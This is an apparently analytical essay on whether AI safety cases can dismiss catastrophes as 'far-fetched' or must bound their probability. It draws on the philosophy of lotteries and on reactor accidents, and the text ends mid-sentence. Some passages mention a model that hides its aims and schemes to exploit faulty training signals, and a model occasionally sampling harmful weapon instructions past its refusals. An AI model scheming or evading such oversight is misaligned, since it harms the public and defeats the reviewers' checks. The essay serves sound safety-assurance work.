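Collins should be 90% sure that he is a brain in a vat if he goes by probability. If he goes by far-fetchedness, he should instead believe that he has won the lottery, because that is a much smaller departure from the world he took himself to live in. The two rankings differ, whichever answer is right. Safety case writers who rely on a probability threshold are therefore bounding the outcome's probability, even if they call the outcome far-fetched.

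### Distance from how things are

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has proposed a modal account of risk, where "modal" means having to do with what could have happened. On this account, the risk of an outcome depends on how much about the actual world would have to change, at a minimum, for it to happen. An outcome is an easy possibility if very little would have to change. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of a worn-out car that is always on the brink of breaking down. Outcomes that would require a great deal to change are hard possibilities.

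Pritchard supports this with a pair of stories, which *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2019) examines in detail. In one, a hidden bomb will explode if six particular numbers come up in the next lottery draw, at odds of 14 million to one. In the other, the bomb will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds are the same in both stories but thinks the lottery bomb is clearly riskier.

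Ebert and colleagues put both stories to 105 people. The most common answer was that they would prefer to live near the second bomb, which fits Pritchard's view. But most judged the two risks equal, and only about a third thought the lottery bomb riskier. Some may also have preferred the second bomb because they doubted the stipulated odds and thought it less likely to explode. A bookmaker offered Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 on a football result like the one in the story, and three independent events at those odds would all happen only once in 125 billion times.

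On the modal account, winning the lottery is a close possibility because little would have to change for it to happen. *How to play the lottery safely* quotes Pritchard's remark that a world in which he wins is just like this one except for a few coloured balls. How close a misprinted score is depends on the newspaper. If two editors check every score, several people have to make mistakes on the same night, but if one tired person types the scores at midnight, a single wrong keystroke is enough.

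Similarly, whether harm from the rare input is far-fetched depends on the model. If the model already has the weakness, only the words somebody types have to change for it to produce the harmful output, so that output is about as close as the lottery win. If the model never learned anything useful about weapons, far more would have to change. Two developers could therefore have identical test results even though only one of them was close to a catastrophe.

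Collins similarly argues that a healthy traveller's chance of dying from a blood clot in the lungs before a holiday is unlike a lottery, because nobody draws travellers at random. Death is a close possibility only for somebody who already has a condition that puts them at risk, such as an untreated clot in the leg. People can sometimes rule that out for a medical reason, such as taking anti-clotting medicine, rather than by relying on the odds.

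Ebert and colleagues object that the account is of little use to someone making a decision. Suppose you are about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. If it does, nothing would have to change for the drilling to expose you to it, so the risk is as high as it can be. You can therefore judge the risk to be low only by assuming that there is no asbestos. You might have good evidence for this assumption, but if it is wrong, so is your judgement. Developers would have the same problem if they called it far-fetched that their model hides its real aims. The claim would be true only if the model does not hide them, which is what the safety case has to show.

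### Estimating distance without knowing where you are

Collins sketches a way to estimate distance when you do not know which possibility is actual. Suppose that you toss a coin six times. The distance between two sequences is the number of tosses on which they differ, so HHHHHH and HHHTTT are three apart. If you care only about the number of heads, you can sort the sequences into seven groups, from no heads to six. The distance between two groups is the smallest distance between a member of one and a member of the other, which is just the difference in the number of heads. To estimate how far a group is from the actual result, Collins averages its distance from all seven groups, including itself:

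$$D(i)=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j=0}^{6}|i-j|.$$

| Number of heads | Estimated distance from the actual result |
|---|---|
| 0 or 6 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 5 | 2.29 |
| 2 or 4 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 1.71 |

Six heads is thus more far-fetched than three, although HHHHHH is as probable as any other single sequence. The calculation does not use probabilities. Collins hopes that the same idea explains why we know that an ice cube has melted after several hours in warm water. Physics allows the particles to move so that the ice stays frozen, but this would take extraordinary coordination among a vast number of them. Almost certainly, no small change to their actual movements would keep the ice frozen.

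Collins only conjectures that the method works beyond simple examples. He also leaves open how far away an outcome must be before one may ignore it, though he suggests that this depends on the stakes. The method's results also depend on how people group the possibilities. If reviewers distinguished only "catastrophe" from "no catastrophe", they would have two groups, each as far from the other, so the method could not rank them.

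### Departure from how things normally go

Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions Of Safety*, argues that "close" has two meanings. He starts with a well-known example in which Sharon sees a rock that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the rock, so she is right by luck. Dutant then changes the story so that the sheep always hides behind this rock because it is shaped like a sheep. Sharon now had hardly any chance of being wrong, but she still does not seem to know that there is a sheep in the field.

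An outcome is *counterfactually* close if a slight change in the circumstances shortly beforehand would have produced it. In the revised story, a field without a sheep is not close in this sense. An outcome is *normally* close if it occurs in some variant of the actual situation that is at least as normal as the actual one. Dutant says the empty field is normally close, because it would be perfectly normal for there to be no sheep behind the rock.

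He gives four rough rules for these variants. They contain the same kinds of things in roughly the same places, so no dinosaurs appear in Central Park. They obey the same basic laws of nature, with few exceptions. They do not break everyday regularities more than the actual world does, so if a woman does not normally lie, one should not add a world in which she lies. They do not contain less typical results of chance, such as a run of 100 heads in a world with only 100 coin tosses.

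Under the rule about everyday regularities, whether an outcome is far-fetched can depend on whether something similar has already happened. Dutant imagines a driver who correctly identifies a barn while another building stands out of sight behind the hill. In one version, the other building is also a real barn, but the villagers had tossed a coin to decide whether to build two fakes instead. In the other, it is a fake, and they had tossed a coin to decide which side of the hill to put it on. The driver came equally close to seeing a fake in both versions, but fake barns are normally close only in the second, because the existing fake has already broken the regularity. By the same reasoning, once one deployed model has given a stranger instructions for a weapon, it is harder to call it abnormal for a similar model to do so.

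If normality is the test, a particular lottery ticket winning is still a close possibility, because it would not be odd. A misprint in a careful newspaper is a distant one, which fits the judgement that readers know the score of a game from reading the report. Whether the rare input is far-fetched depends on where people use the model. If employees use it to summarise their own documents, a bizarre prompt that unlocks weapons advice may be a real departure from what normally happens, but on a public service it is normal for people to look for such prompts.

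Dutant suggests that objective risk is what matters for deciding what to do, and that normality is a shortcut people use when they do not know the details. He imagines a party where most of the drinks contain a drug that causes hallucinations, and a guest who happens to pick up a clean glass. It would still be wrong for the guest to drive home, even though hallucinating is not a normal consequence of having a drink. A guest who did not know about the drug might have an excuse. This example gives developers a strong reason not to exclude an outcome merely because it would be abnormal. They must also know that nothing in the actual circumstances has made it likely.

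### Events that call for an explanation

Martin Smith, who co-wrote *Varieties of Risk*, defines an "abnormal" event as one that needs an explanation. If the lights start to flicker and someone says "that's not normal", they mean there must be a reason, such as faulty wiring. In an example that Collins quotes from Smith's earlier work, a young, fit friend dies of a heart attack, and we would wonder whether he had a virus or a heart defect. If he had won the lottery, we might be equally surprised, but we would not look for an explanation. On this account, which Ebert and colleagues call "normic", the risk of an outcome depends on how normal the world could be if the outcome occurred.

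This avoids the difficulty about the asbestos. The actual world is always as close to itself as possible, but it may not be normal, because abnormal things happen. So you can ask how normal it would be for the wall to contain asbestos without first deciding whether it does.

The account also explains the newspaper and lottery cases. A misprint calls for an explanation, such as a typing error or a bad report from the ground, and a winning ticket does not. The account is harder to apply to the rare input. Engineers would certainly look for an explanation after a harmful output, which suggests that the event is abnormal. But they might find only that the model had always had the flaw and that someone had finally typed the words that triggered it, which would be an ordinary explanation. For a safety case, it seems better to ask how strange the explanation would have to be than whether anyone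 would want one.

A harmful output is even less far-fetched if the model hides its aims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a system that schemes to produce harmful outputs specifically where its training signal is faulty. Since nobody has a good way to tell where those faults are, the sketch assumes that every error has the worst possible result. It must then show that the actions available to the system could not cause unacceptable harm in a few steps.

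Ebert and colleagues admit that the normic account ignores some differences that obviously matter. They add a third bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up in a lottery. The odds are about a billion to one, compared with 14 million to one for the earlier lottery bomb. But no lottery result calls for an explanation, so the two lottery bombs are equally risky on the normic account. They are also equally risky on the modal account. Ebert and colleagues therefore suggest that "risk" covers two legitimate notions, one based on probability and the other on normality, and they reject the modal notion. They leave open when each notion should apply. In safety work, bounding an outcome's probability corresponds to the first notion and ruling the outcome out corresponds to the second, and a reviewer will often want to see both.

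### Near or far, likely or unlikely

Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of outcome.

| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | A clapped-out car breaks down. | A particular lottery ticket wins. (Disputed for some lotteries.) |
| **Far-fetched** | A guest picks up a drugged glass from a tray on which most glasses contain the drug. (Disputed.) | An ice cube stays frozen for hours in warm water. |

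When a machine draws the balls in a lottery, a win for another ticket is near to actuality because a small change could have produced it. *Safety, lotteries, and failures of the imagination* points out that the organisers might instead choose the winner by a process that would have given a different result only if the world had been very different. A win for any other ticket would then be far from actuality, however fair the odds had looked to the players. So knowing that an unlikely outcome depends on a lottery is not enough to call it near, and one has to look at the mechanism too.

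A more basic dispute is whether an outcome can be both likely and far-fetched. If closeness is counterfactual, it cannot, because Dutant holds that anything with a high chance of happening is close, however abnormal it is. If closeness depends on normality, it can, and the drugged glass is an example. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, argues that safety from error depends on what is close rather than on what is probable. He allows that, in extreme cases, people can know things that are objectively improbable. In the situations that interest him, many small risks add up to a large one. Each of many beliefs may be safe from error, and so may the belief that all of them are true, even though it is probable that at least one is false.

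Even if this is right as a theory of knowledge, it would be a bad rule for a safety case. Developers who think a catastrophe will probably happen cannot set it aside just because it would be strange. Far-fetchedness can therefore justify excluding an outcome only if the outcome is also unlikely.

Each boundary in the table is also a matter of degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes Pritchard's example of a sniper whose bullet misses. The target is luckier if the bullet misses by a centimetre than by a metre, because less would have had to change for it to hit. The same article warns against expecting a definite answer about which possibilities count as close.

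### What engineers mean by "not credible"

Engineers make a similar judgement when they call an accident "not credible" or place it outside a plant's design basis. They often do so only because the accident has a low probability, although the wording suggests that it is far-fetched.

In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, a personal essay about probabilistic risk assessment, the risk consultant Woody Epstein calls some accidents "unexampled". Nobody may have thought of them, or they may result from a combination of seemingly unrelated events. Or somebody may have thought of them but given them little attention because their probability looked tiny and there was no record of one happening. Epstein writes that decision-makers choose a point on a graph of probability against deaths and in effect say "I'll bet the event won't happen."

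In the 1970s, American nuclear regulators sorted reactor accidents into nine classes. Class 9 consisted of successive failures more severe than the design basis allowed for. Companies did not have to discuss these accidents in their environmental reports because the regulators considered them so improbable.

On 28 March 1979, such a series of failures happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened, as designed, and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped. In 1980 the regulators withdrew the exemption for Class 9.

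None of these steps required a large departure from the normal course of events. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. The WASH-1400 study had also traced much of reactor risk to small leaks and human error. The accident at Three Mile Island was therefore merely improbable, but the regulators had excluded it as if it were far-fetched. One such case cannot show how often engineers make this mistake, since nobody investigates the excluded accidents that never happen.

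Epstein gives a reason to expect rare conditions to cause a larger share of failures in well-run plants. While he was studying the software for the Space Shuttle's main engines in 1991, his colleague Herb Hecht told him that rarely used code fails more often than frequently used code. In well-tested systems, engineers have already removed the common failures, so a large share of the remaining ones come from rare conditions, and these tend to have worse consequences. Hecht also found that all the software that failed under a combination of three rare conditions also failed, perhaps less severely, under two, and three-quarters of the software that failed under two also failed under one. A rare failure in such a system may therefore be the start of a severe accident. Epstein believes this also holds for chemical and nuclear plants, though Hecht's evidence came only from software.

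### The imagination objection

An outcome may seem far-fetched only because the person judging it cannot imagine how it would happen. Ebert and colleagues describe research in which people judged events to be more probable the more easily they could imagine or recall them. This could explain people's judgments about Pritchard's bombs without appealing to distance, since six lottery numbers coming up is easy to imagine without the long story needed to explain how the weakest horse could win the Grand National by ten furlongs.

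The way an outcome is described can also change how seriously people take it. *The Psychological Basis of the Harman-Vogel Paradox* (2011) discusses a man who parked his car on Avenue A an hour ago. It seems easy to say he knows the car is there, and harder to say he knows nobody has stolen it and driven it away, even though the second claim follows from the first. Mentioning the theft does not make it more likely. Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, likewise traces the puzzle about lotteries to the flexible ways people represent and reason about the world.

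A reader's comment on *Safety Cases Explained* applies this worry to AI. People often assure others that they have thought of everything, then later say it was reasonable to miss something that had seemed irrelevant. The reader's example is a moonrise that set off a missile warning system. The problem would be worse with an AI system more intelligent than its developers, because it could think of things they had not. A lack of knowledge can have the same effect as a lack of imagination. An incident at Davis-Besse had shown how a stuck valve could mislead operators, but no clear warning about it reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

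Collins has a reply, because he treats closeness as objective. An assessor who calls a close outcome far-fetched is wrong, just as somebody with poor data may be wrong about a probability. The mistake does not show that far-fetchedness exists only in the assessor's mind. This defends the concept but does not help anyone apply it. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions* reports the philosopher John Hawthorne's survey of what "close" might mean: having a non-negligible chance, being an ordinary danger, being something that could easily have happened, or being similar to the actual world. Each reading has problems, and Hawthorne concludes that none is neutral. If closeness means similarity, for instance, far too many errors count as close, because tiny physical changes can have wildly different results. A developer and a reviewer could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether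 an outcome is far-fetched.

Ebert and colleagues suggest a different reply. If abnormal events are those that need a lot of explaining, the difficulty of imagining an event may be a proper way to judge how abnormal it is, rather than a poor way to judge its probability. They distinguish picturing an event from working out how and why it could happen, and only the latter bears on normality. Reviewers can therefore ask people to write down the most ordinary story that ends in the catastrophe. However, people may fail to produce one because they don't know enough. In 1978, only somebody who knew about the valve at Davis-Besse could have written an ordinary story of Three Mile Island.

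Exclusions are more vulnerable than probability estimates to events that nobody has thought of, although nobody can estimate the probability of such events either. Analysts who bound a risk can add an allowance for whatever they have overlooked, as Ord and colleagues do with the chance that an argument is unsound. An exclusion contains no such allowance unless somebody adds it separately.

Collins's traveller provides a better answer. She rules out a fatal clot because she knows something about her own body that removes the usual cause. Similarly, developers who know that a model has no access to any outside network have a reason to call some kinds of escape far-fetched. Neither reason depends on how imaginative the person is. Imagination still matters for the claim that every route to the outcome requires the missing condition, but that claim is much narrower than "we cannot see how this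 could happen", and outsiders can challenge it directly.

### Questions for a reviewer

When a safety case claims that an outcome is far-fetched, a reviewer could ask the developer:

1. What exactly would have to be different for this to happen? The answer should list the changes and say whether one cause could produce several of them.
2. Is any of it already in place? A flaw in the model brings the outcome closer, even if no test has triggered it.
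3. How do you know that the missing conditions are missing? A clean test record may support a low probability without showing that a weakness is absent.
4. Has this happened before, or nearly happened, in this system or a similar one? Who would have told you if it had?
5. What is the most ordinary story that ends in this outcome? People who did not write the safety case should try to tell it too.
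6. Does "normal" describe the setting in which people will use the system, including those who will try to break it, or only the setting in which you tested it?
7. How likely do you think the outcome is? If you think it likely, or have no idea, why should its strangeness matter?
8. What observation would make you put the outcome back into the safety case, and who is watching for it?

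## Why can a one-in-a-million draw not be dismissed as far-fetched?

A bad outcome in a random draw can be improbable without being far-fetched, even at odds of a million to one. Alex Honnold's climb of El Capitan, a sheer rock face in California, without a rope is a similar case. The Philosophers' Magazine points out that he was unlikely to die, because he was the best in the world at this kind of climbing and had trained for it all his life. But one misplaced foot would have killed him, so someone watching from the ground could have thought his death improbable but not far-fetched.

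### The close-shave principle

The philosopher John Collins named this idea in a 2006 essay, "Lotteries and the Close Shave Principle". As he states it, a person knows a claim only if it holds in every possibility "very close to actuality" that the person thinks has any chance of being the actual one. By "very close" he means that moving a few particles would be enough to make the possibility actual.

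His principle is about knowledge, but it applies to safety cases because developers who exclude a catastrophe are in effect claiming to know that it will not happen. If the catastrophe is a very close possibility and their evidence leaves it open, they do not know this, so they have no right to exclude it. For risks, the principle therefore means that an outcome one would escape only narrowly is not far-fetched, however improbable it is.

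The original wording of the principle has a loophole. Collins describes "Paranoid Joe", who receives a lottery ticket as a present, believes without evidence that the lottery is rigged, and gives his ticket no chance of winning. Joe satisfies the principle because he assigns a probability of zero to the close possibility in which he wins, but he does not know that he will lose. A developer who excludes an outcome also treats its probability as zero, and could satisfy the principle without knowing that the outcome will not happen. Collins closes the loophole with a stricter version, which depends on whether the person's evidence rules out the close possibility, whatever probability the person gives it.

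Even the stricter version of the test is only a necessary condition for excluding an outcome. An outcome can pass because it is not close, and the developers may still have no good reason to exclude it.

### The argument for a fair lottery

Suppose that a lottery has a million tickets and that something terrible happens if ticket 417 wins. The argument against calling this far-fetched goes as follows:

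1. Some ticket must win.
2. No ticket is special. The machine treats all the balls alike, so nothing in the world stands in the way of ticket 417 more than in the way of any other.
3. If ticket 417 loses, it could still have won had a few balls fallen differently.
4. A win for ticket 417 is therefore a close possibility, and by the close-shave principle nobody knows before the draw that it will lose.
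5. So a safety case cannot exclude the terrible outcome as far-fetched. It has to state the chance, one in a million, and argue that this is low enough.

The first two steps cause trouble even for people who reject the close-shave principle, because they lead to Kyburg's awkward consequence that excluding every ticket with long odds leaves no winner. Keeping each ticket's probability avoids this problem, since a million chances of one in a million add up to 1, not to the zero we get by counting each as zero.

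People can know only the odds of a fair lottery. Likewise, developers may be able to certify that an outcome has a probability below one in a million, but not that it will not happen. In *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, Assa (2026) draws a related distinction for institutions that manage financial and other risks. Some claims about risk are well enough supported for certification or a board's signature, while others justify only a "working commitment", such as extra monitoring or a temporary restriction. Assa thinks probability remains indispensable but that a probability threshold cannot define either status, partly because of lotteries.

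Ernest Sosa holds that lottery players do know they will lose. He thinks people deny this because they confuse two conditions on knowledge. The first is that the belief could not easily have been false. He thinks the players meet this condition, since their belief is true in most nearby possibilities. The second is that they would not have held the belief if it had been false. They fail this one, because a player with the winning ticket would also have expected to lose, given the same odds.

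Sosa does not think knowledge requires the second condition, but it is a useful test of a safety case. An argument based only on long odds would be the same even if the catastrophe were going to happen tomorrow. A newspaper report passes this test because it would have named another winner if there had been one.

### Which risks are lotteries?

If every improbable misfortune were like losing or winning a lottery, nobody could rule any of them out. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel came close to treating them this way. He suggested that when you park in an area where thieves are active, you in effect enter a lottery in which they pick cars more or less at random. He concluded that you don't know your car is still where you left it, just as you don't know that a lottery ticket will lose.

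Collins replies that thieves do not normally work like lotteries. Whether a theft could easily have happened depends on whether a thief was nearby, what he was looking for and how well you locked the car. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Aspects of Knowing*, a review of the book containing the 2006 essay, reports that Collins agrees the owner doesn't know the car is safe if a gang really does draw lots to decide which car to steal. The probability of theft could be the same in both cases, but only the owner in the gang case would have escaped by the luck of a draw.

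A bizarre outcome can also be a close possibility if there is a real draw behind it. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology* describes an example in which aliens hold a lottery to decide whether to destroy the Earth, while someone unaware of it predicts having pizza tomorrow. Hawthorne compares the aliens to an unseen sniper who keeps missing a person crossing the road. The danger may count against the prediction even if the person never thinks of it. A safety case writer who dismissed the alien scenario would be right in our world but wrong in the example, because the aliens really are holding a lottery there, and the writer cannot judge whether they are by how silly the story sounds.

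Pritchard (2022), in *In defence of the modal account of legal risk*, imagines a lottery that everyone must enter and whose "winner" dies horribly. He concludes that every player is at high risk, because the bad outcome is so close. The close-shave principle does not require this conclusion, which would be hard to accept as a guide to action. If officials could abolish either this lottery or a more distant danger that was a thousand times as likely to kill each person, abolishing the second would save far more lives. *Three conceptions of risk* argues that accounts like Pritchard's are unacceptable in any theory of how people ought to decide. The close-shave principle covers only what sort of argument can clear a risk, and the size of the risk is still measured by its probability.

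Pritchard also applies his account to nuclear power. If a plant has only one safety system, with no backup, he considers a disaster similar to a lottery event, however rarely the system fails. A second safety system makes a disaster less likely and also more distant, because more has to go wrong.

The review of Collins's essay contains an example that puts pressure on this. Suppose that you hold ticket 13 in a lottery where any other number wins outright if it comes up. If 13 comes up, the organisers hold a second draw, and whichever number comes up then is the winner. With 1,000 tickets, your chance is

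$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The reviewer thinks a win for ticket 13 is no longer a very close possibility, because it requires two favorable draws. But the reviewer also thinks you still don't seem to know you will lose. If both points are right, the close-shave principle does not fully explain why lottery players lack knowledge.

For an engineer, the second draw is like a back-up system that fails at random. Pritchard can fairly say that disaster now needs two failures, but two is not many, and anyone who relies on the back-up is still relying on odds. The safest conclusion is that the back-up makes disaster less likely. To rule disaster out, the engineers would have to know of some feature of the back-up that keeps it from failing when the main system does.

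### The rubbish chute

A theory that explains why lottery players don't know they will lose must not imply that people know almost nothing. The standard test is Sosa's example of a woman who drops a bag of rubbish down her apartment block's chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. The bag might snag on the way, though this is very unlikely. Nearly every philosopher who discusses the case agrees that she knows the bag will soon be in the basement.

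If knowledge requires a belief to be true in *all* nearby possibilities, neither the lottery player nor the woman at the chute knows, but if it requires truth in only *most* of them, both do. *How to play the lottery safely* sets out a compromise that Pritchard proposed in 2007, under which a belief must be true in all the *very* close possibilities and in most of the merely close ones. A lottery win is a very close possibility, but Pritchard thinks a snag is not. At most, he thinks, the chute has a defect so slight that hardly any bag would catch on it, and many details would have to change before this bag did.

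The chute matters to safety cases because much of engineering resembles it. A relief valve that has always closed, or a program that has always returned the right answer, has a good record and no known reason to fail. If the snag is as close a possibility as the lottery win, engineers can never rule out the failure of any such part. They would have to estimate the probability of every failure, and they rarely have the evidence to do so when the probability is very low.

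Pritchard's compromise has several critics. In *How to play the lottery safely*, Haicheng Zhao notes that Pritchard judges closeness by intuition and has no principled way to measure it. According to 3:16 AM, Hawthorne applies his worry about similarity to the chute, arguing that there may be possibilities extremely similar to ours in which the bag gets stuck. A theory based on similarity would then deny that the woman knows. *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries* (2012) argues more generally that any version of the theory that explains why players don't know they will lose will also lead to scepticism.

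*Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020), by Zhao and Baumann, argues that Pritchard's solution fails and that the same problem threatens every current theory that requires a belief to hold up across close possibilities, as well as those that replace closeness with normality. So a developer cannot escape the difficulty simply by calling an outcome "abnormal" instead of "distant".

Sosa avoids the dilemma by holding that the player and the woman both know. Zhao replies that this leaves unexplained why people treat the cases differently. The woman would still have expected the bag to arrive even if it were going to snag, so her belief fails the same condition as the player's. If people confuse the two conditions when they think about lotteries, they should also confuse them when they think about chutes, but they don't.

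An engineer can often tell chutes from lotteries by inspection, although none of this gives a rule for doing so. If the chute has a rough edge that catches about one bag in 10,000, depending on how the bag tumbles, a snag is a lottery-style risk, and the owner has to bound it. If the chute is smooth and three times as wide as any bag, a snag would need something else to have gone wrong, such as a mattress stuck halfway down. The owner can't distinguish these chutes from the record alone. A run of 10,000 bags without a snag shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in 10,000, and even the rough chute would produce such a run more than a third of the time.

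### The swollen ball

Zhao's main argument against Pritchard is an example in which a player called Lottie picks three numbers from 1 to 100, including 13. She concludes that she will lose because her odds of winning are 1 in 161,700. A couple of hours later, a freak chemical effect makes ball 13 swell too much to fit through the machine's chute. For Lottie to win, somebody would now have to open the machine, notice the ball and fix it before the draw. Her win has become a distant possibility, so her belief that she will lose meets Pritchard's condition.

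It seems absurd that Lottie should therefore come to know that she will lose, since she has learned nothing and her reasons are the same as before. Everyone else who picked 13 would also come to know that they will lose, while players with other numbers would not. Hawthorne gives a similar example of an optimist who believes that the lion in front of him will not attack. He is in no danger because, unknown to him, the lion is glued to the ground, but this does not make his belief any better.

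Zhao concludes that the closeness of a win is irrelevant and adds a condition about whether people are aware of nearby ways they might be wrong. Supporters of the close-shave principle can accept much of this, because the principle never made distance sufficient for knowledge. But the example shows that a safety case can exclude an outcome only if there is in fact an obstacle to it and the writers know what that obstacle is.

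Suppose a model cannot leak dangerous information, but only because of a bug that nobody has noticed. Its developer is in Lottie's position. The next software update may fix the bug, and if the developer had ruled out a leak because it seemed unlikely, nobody would realise that it had become possible.

### Smith on what the odds can justify

Martin Smith goes further than Collins and denies that the odds even justify a lottery player in believing that the ticket will lose. He argues from the idea of "normic support", which Collins quotes. Evidence gives a claim normic support if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. Smith holds that a person is justified in believing something only if their evidence gives it this kind of support.

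If a player's only evidence is that a lottery is fair and has a million tickets, a win would need no more explanation than a loss, so her evidence gives no normic support to the belief that she will lose. She may be 99.9999% confident of losing and would be foolish to spend the prize money in advance, but on Smith's view she should not simply believe that she will lose. Adding tickets would not change this.

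Courts seem to draw a similar line. Pritchard discusses why it seems wrong to find someone liable in a civil case on statistics alone, even when other evidence that makes liability less probable would be enough. He thinks a verdict based only on statistics could too easily be mistaken, and that requiring corroborating evidence in criminal trials makes wrongful convictions more distant possibilities.

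Collins thinks lotteries are special because of an objective fact about how close a win is, while Smith thinks they are special because there is nothing to explain. Both agree that lowering the bound on an outcome's probability does not rule the outcome out. A reader who accepts Sosa's view of lotteries will not be persuaded by either argument, but still cannot rule out every ticket.

### Three hard cases

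Encryption often depends on a secret key, a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, possible keys. A machine that made a trillion guesses a second for 14 billion years would have about one chance in 770 million of finding the right one. Guessing it on the first try is extremely unlikely but still possible.

*Ideas Behind Kolmogorov Complexity and Related Kolmogorov's Ideas about The Physical Impossibility* explains why a cut-off on probability would not justify dismissing such a draw. A rule that declared every event with a probability of $2^{-100}$ or less impossible would rule out every sequence of 100 coin tosses, although anyone can produce one by tossing a coin 100 times. It would also rule out the computer's choice of the secret key.

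How much would have to change for a wrong guess to be right depends on how the guesser works. If the guesser tosses a separate coin for each of the 128 digits, it gets 64 wrong on average, so dozens of tosses would usually have to land differently. If a program computes all the digits from one starting number, changing that number may be enough. A security engineer does not need to settle which case applies, because the probability of a correct guess is low enough to accept the risk in both, provided that the keys are random. A program that picks keys from only a few million possibilities is a far more serious danger than a lucky guess.

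An ice cube in warm water has a minute chance of staying frozen, and this chance is a test for Collins's principle. If that possibility were close, nobody would know that the ice had melted. Collins answers that it is almost certainly not close.

Collins's "almost certainly" means that the particles are very probably not in one of the rare arrangements from which a slight change would keep the ice frozen. So even this judgement of distance depends partly on a probability, though it is the probability that the outcome is close rather than that it happens.

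A very improbable physical event can still be a close possibility. Suppose a bomb will explode if one particular atom decays within the next second, and that this is as improbable as the ice still being frozen. Only one atom would have to behave differently for the bomb to explode. Under the close-shave principle, the bomb's owner therefore has to defend the stated probability of an explosion, while somebody who says the ice has melted does not have to defend a probability.

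Hawthorne shows that without some such distinction, if every tiny physical chance creates a close possibility, there is always a close possibility in which you have a brain aneurysm in the next five minutes, and almost no belief about the future is safe from error. Collins requires that an outcome be reachable by changing very few things. This restriction works well for ice, but less well where one small change can grow into a large one, as in weather or on a crowded road. Hawthorne's worry about similarity remains in those cases.

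**Ten independent coincidences.** Suppose that an accident needs ten separate things to go wrong on the same day, and that each has a one-in-four chance. The probability is

$$\left(\frac14\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

which is about the same as for one ticket in a million. On a typical day, two or three of the ten things go wrong, so seven or eight more would have to. That is a much larger change than a few balls falling differently. Collins discusses Brian Weatherson's example of a football fan whose team is eight goals down with 15 minutes left. The fan stops taking a comeback seriously after a housemate mocks him, although its probability has not changed. A comeback needs a long run of kicks and passes to go right, and he can reasonably set it aside.

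The accident requires only ten conditions, and in a real plant some of them can persist. Somebody may leave a valve shut for months or switch off a noisy alarm. Once eight of the ten conditions are in place, the accident needs only two more, with a chance of one in 16. An outcome that was far-fetched when the designers assessed it can therefore become much more likely without anyone changing the design. Engineers who exclude such an accident need to keep checking how many of the conditions already hold.

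### A model that draws its answers at random

A language model usually writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computer picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses 999,999 times out of a million. The other time, the computer happens to pick "Sure" instead of "Sorry" as the first word, and the model goes on to give the instructions.

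This is a lottery-style risk in the strictest sense. The dangerous answer requires no new skill, clever attacker or computer fault. With the same user, question and model, a different random number is enough to turn a refusal into the dangerous answer. The developer may be able to show that one in a million is acceptable for this question, but cannot call the answer far-fetched. In the procedure of Clymer and colleagues, such a risk belongs in the step that assesses each subsystem on its own.

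A model that has never learned any chemistry could still produce correct instructions by happening to pick the right words one after another. If the instructions were 500 words long and each correct word had a one-in-100 chance, the probability would be $100^{-500}$, or $10^{-1000}$. This resembles the frozen ice cube, since hundreds of separate choices would have to come out right with nothing to coordinate them. The developer can exclude this outcome as long as there is good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

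Ordinary tests may not distinguish these models, because both would probably refuse or fail 1,000 times in a row. To show that the first model's rate for this question was below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean answers. The developer could do better by reading the probabilities that the model assigns and multiplying them along a given answer. However, the instructions could be worded in countless ways, and the developer would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

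Developers can also change the draw by excluding the least likely tokens at each step, as many systems do. If "Sure" falls below the cut-off, the computer can't pick it. This is a real obstacle that the developer knows about, unlike Lottie's swollen ball, but it applies only to that question in that wording. A different prompt may raise "Sure" above the cut-off. Even if developers remove the randomness altogether, so that the computer always picks the most likely token, the outcome still depends on what users type, and a slight rewording may be enough to produce the dangerous answer.

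A filter that checks each answer works like the second draw for ticket 13. If the model produces a harmful answer one time in a million, and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000 independently of how the answer arose, the combined probability is one in a billion. That may be a good reason to deploy the model, but the probability is not zero, and a service with millions of users runs that risk many times a day.

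### What a near miss shows

How close an accident felt is an unreliable guide to how close it was. *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss* (2011) proposes that situations feel improbable when they are easy to describe but hard to produce. People would find a lottery draw of 1-2-3-4-5-6 astonishing, though it is as probable as any other. A randomly located event also feels more improbable if it happens near the observer or a well-known landmark. On this account, a player whose number is one digit away from the winning number may feel that she nearly won because the difference is so easy to state, even though in a fair draw her ticket was no closer to winning than any other losing ticket.

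The same error can lead people to underrate a danger. When the model in the earlier example refuses, the refusal doesn't show how close the computer came to picking "Sure". This is true even of a million refusals, though any of those draws could have produced "Sure" instead. Developers can't rely on warning signs for a risk like this, so they have to estimate the probability directly.

With the ten coincidences, near misses are informative. If each condition has an independent one-in-four chance, the number of days with exactly nine conditions, for every day with all ten, is

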